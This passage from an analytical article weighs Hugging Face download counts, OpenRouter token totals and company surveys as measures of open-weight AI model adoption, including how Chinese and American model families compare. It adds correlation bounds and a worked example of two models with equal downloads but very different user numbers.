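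Surveys can reach companies that leave no public trace, but they often measure something broader than model use. According to 龙, UBS found that about 60 per cent of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. Such limits give companies a motive to try cheaper open-weight models, but the figure does not show how many did. The article also reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, deploy their own private or open models on Hugging Face. That figure would count a company with one trial project the same as one that runs its whole business on such models.

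Employees may not know which model they are using. Before Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model, a manager at one of its customers could have honestly said that the company used no Chinese models. South Korean companies that told researchers why they avoided Chinese models may also have been using them unknowingly.

A survey could get better answers by asking companies for totals from their cache records instead of relying on an employee's memory. Artifactory, for example, can record the model files that each piece of software uses, along with codes that identify the exact files. These totals would still leave out models that companies use through outside services.

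### Whether downloads are good enough

*The ATOM Report*, by Lambert and Brand, acknowledges that downloads miss private copies, caches and other hubs. It still finds that all available usage data are "strongly correlated" with downloads, though it gives no correlation coefficient. Lambert and Brand expect the main trends to hold beyond the use they can track.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* calls downloads "by far the most reliable metric" of adoption by the community. The researchers considered OpenRouter but judged its users and choice of models too limited, with a bias towards models that have no API elsewhere. However, they used Hugging Face's internal records to remove repeat downloads, so their claim is much weaker support for the public counts that most analysts have to use.

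Download counts are most reliable for tracking broad trends. Chinese models overtook American ones in both downloads and OpenRouter tokens during 2025, and by early 2026 most new derivatives were built on Chinese models. These measures have different flaws, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

For individual developers, the agreement is much looser. The table combines download totals from *The ATOM Report* with token totals from *State of AI* for the year to November 2025:

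| Family | Downloads | OpenRouter tokens | Tokens per download |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 942 million (March 2026) | 5.59 trillion | 5,900 |
| Llama | 476 million (March 2026) | 3.96 trillion | 8,300 |
| DeepSeek | 128 million (January 2026) | 14.37 trillion | 112,000 |
| Mistral | 124 million (January 2026) | 2.92 trillion | 23,500 |
| OpenAI | 79 million (March 2026) | 1.65 trillion | 20,900 |

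The rank correlation between downloads and tokens is 0.7. With only five families, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The last column is rough because the dates differ, but DeepSeek's figure is 19 times Qwen's, and the difference in dates cannot explain a gap that large. Downloads are therefore a poor way to estimate how much text a particular developer's models process.

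OpenRouter's data, by contrast, miss the small models that people run themselves, which is where Qwen is strongest. Downloads and derivatives are therefore better for studying which models developers build on, and token counts are better for studying demand for hosted models.

### What public data can reveal about private use

Two public measures can agree even if neither matches private use. Suppose downloads and OpenRouter tokens have a correlation of 0.9 across 100 models. The public data would still allow any correlation between downloads and private use, from −1 to 1.

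Evidence from inside companies would change this. If a, the correlation between downloads and tokens, is 0.9, and b, the correlation between tokens and private use, is also 0.9, then the correlation between downloads and private use must be at least

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] = 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62.

Even a modest sample of companies could therefore make the public figures much more informative, provided that the sample was representative.

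Public and private use are probably somewhat connected. Engineers often try a model at home or through an online service before recommending it at work, and a stronger model attracts both kinds of user. Cursor and the bank running Qwen also fit the public trend towards Chinese models, although journalists may report such cases because they are surprising.

Companies may also use a model less than hub data suggests. A company may ban Chinese models, require a long security review or keep an old model because replacing it would be expensive. The South Korean study found a gap of this kind between the models that developers published and those that appeared in major companies' public code.

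### Two models with equal downloads

A worked example shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Models A and B each have 3,000 downloads in a month. Large companies download A through caches, while test software causes nearly all of B's downloads, as vLLM's tests did for OPT-125M. The number of people who use a model that month is

users = D × s × u / r,

where D is the number of downloads, s is the share that comes from working installations, u is the number of people each installation serves, and r is the number of downloads each installation makes in a month. These ranges are invented:

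| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Downloads (D) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Share from working installations (s) | 50–100% | 0–2% |
| People per installation (u) | 100–2,000 | 1–10 |
| Downloads per installation (r) | 1–30 | 1–30 |
| **Users** | **5,000–6 million** | **0–600** |

For A, the lowest estimate is 3,000 × 0.5 × 100 / 30 = 5,000, and the highest is 3,000 × 1 × 2,000 / 1 = 6 million. The ranges for A and B do not overlap, although the download counts are identical. An analyst who did not know which kind of user each model had could say only that each had between zero and 6 million users.

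One extra fact can narrow the range. If A's publisher buys Hugging Face's request logs and finds that each installation checks for the model once a day, r is 30 and the maximum falls from 6 million to 200,000. For B, it would be most useful to know whether the requests come from known test systems.

The upper limits also hold only if no installation is exceptionally large. If a company like Cursor downloaded A and put it into a product with a million users, that single download could represent five times as many people as the revised maximum for all 3,000 downloads.
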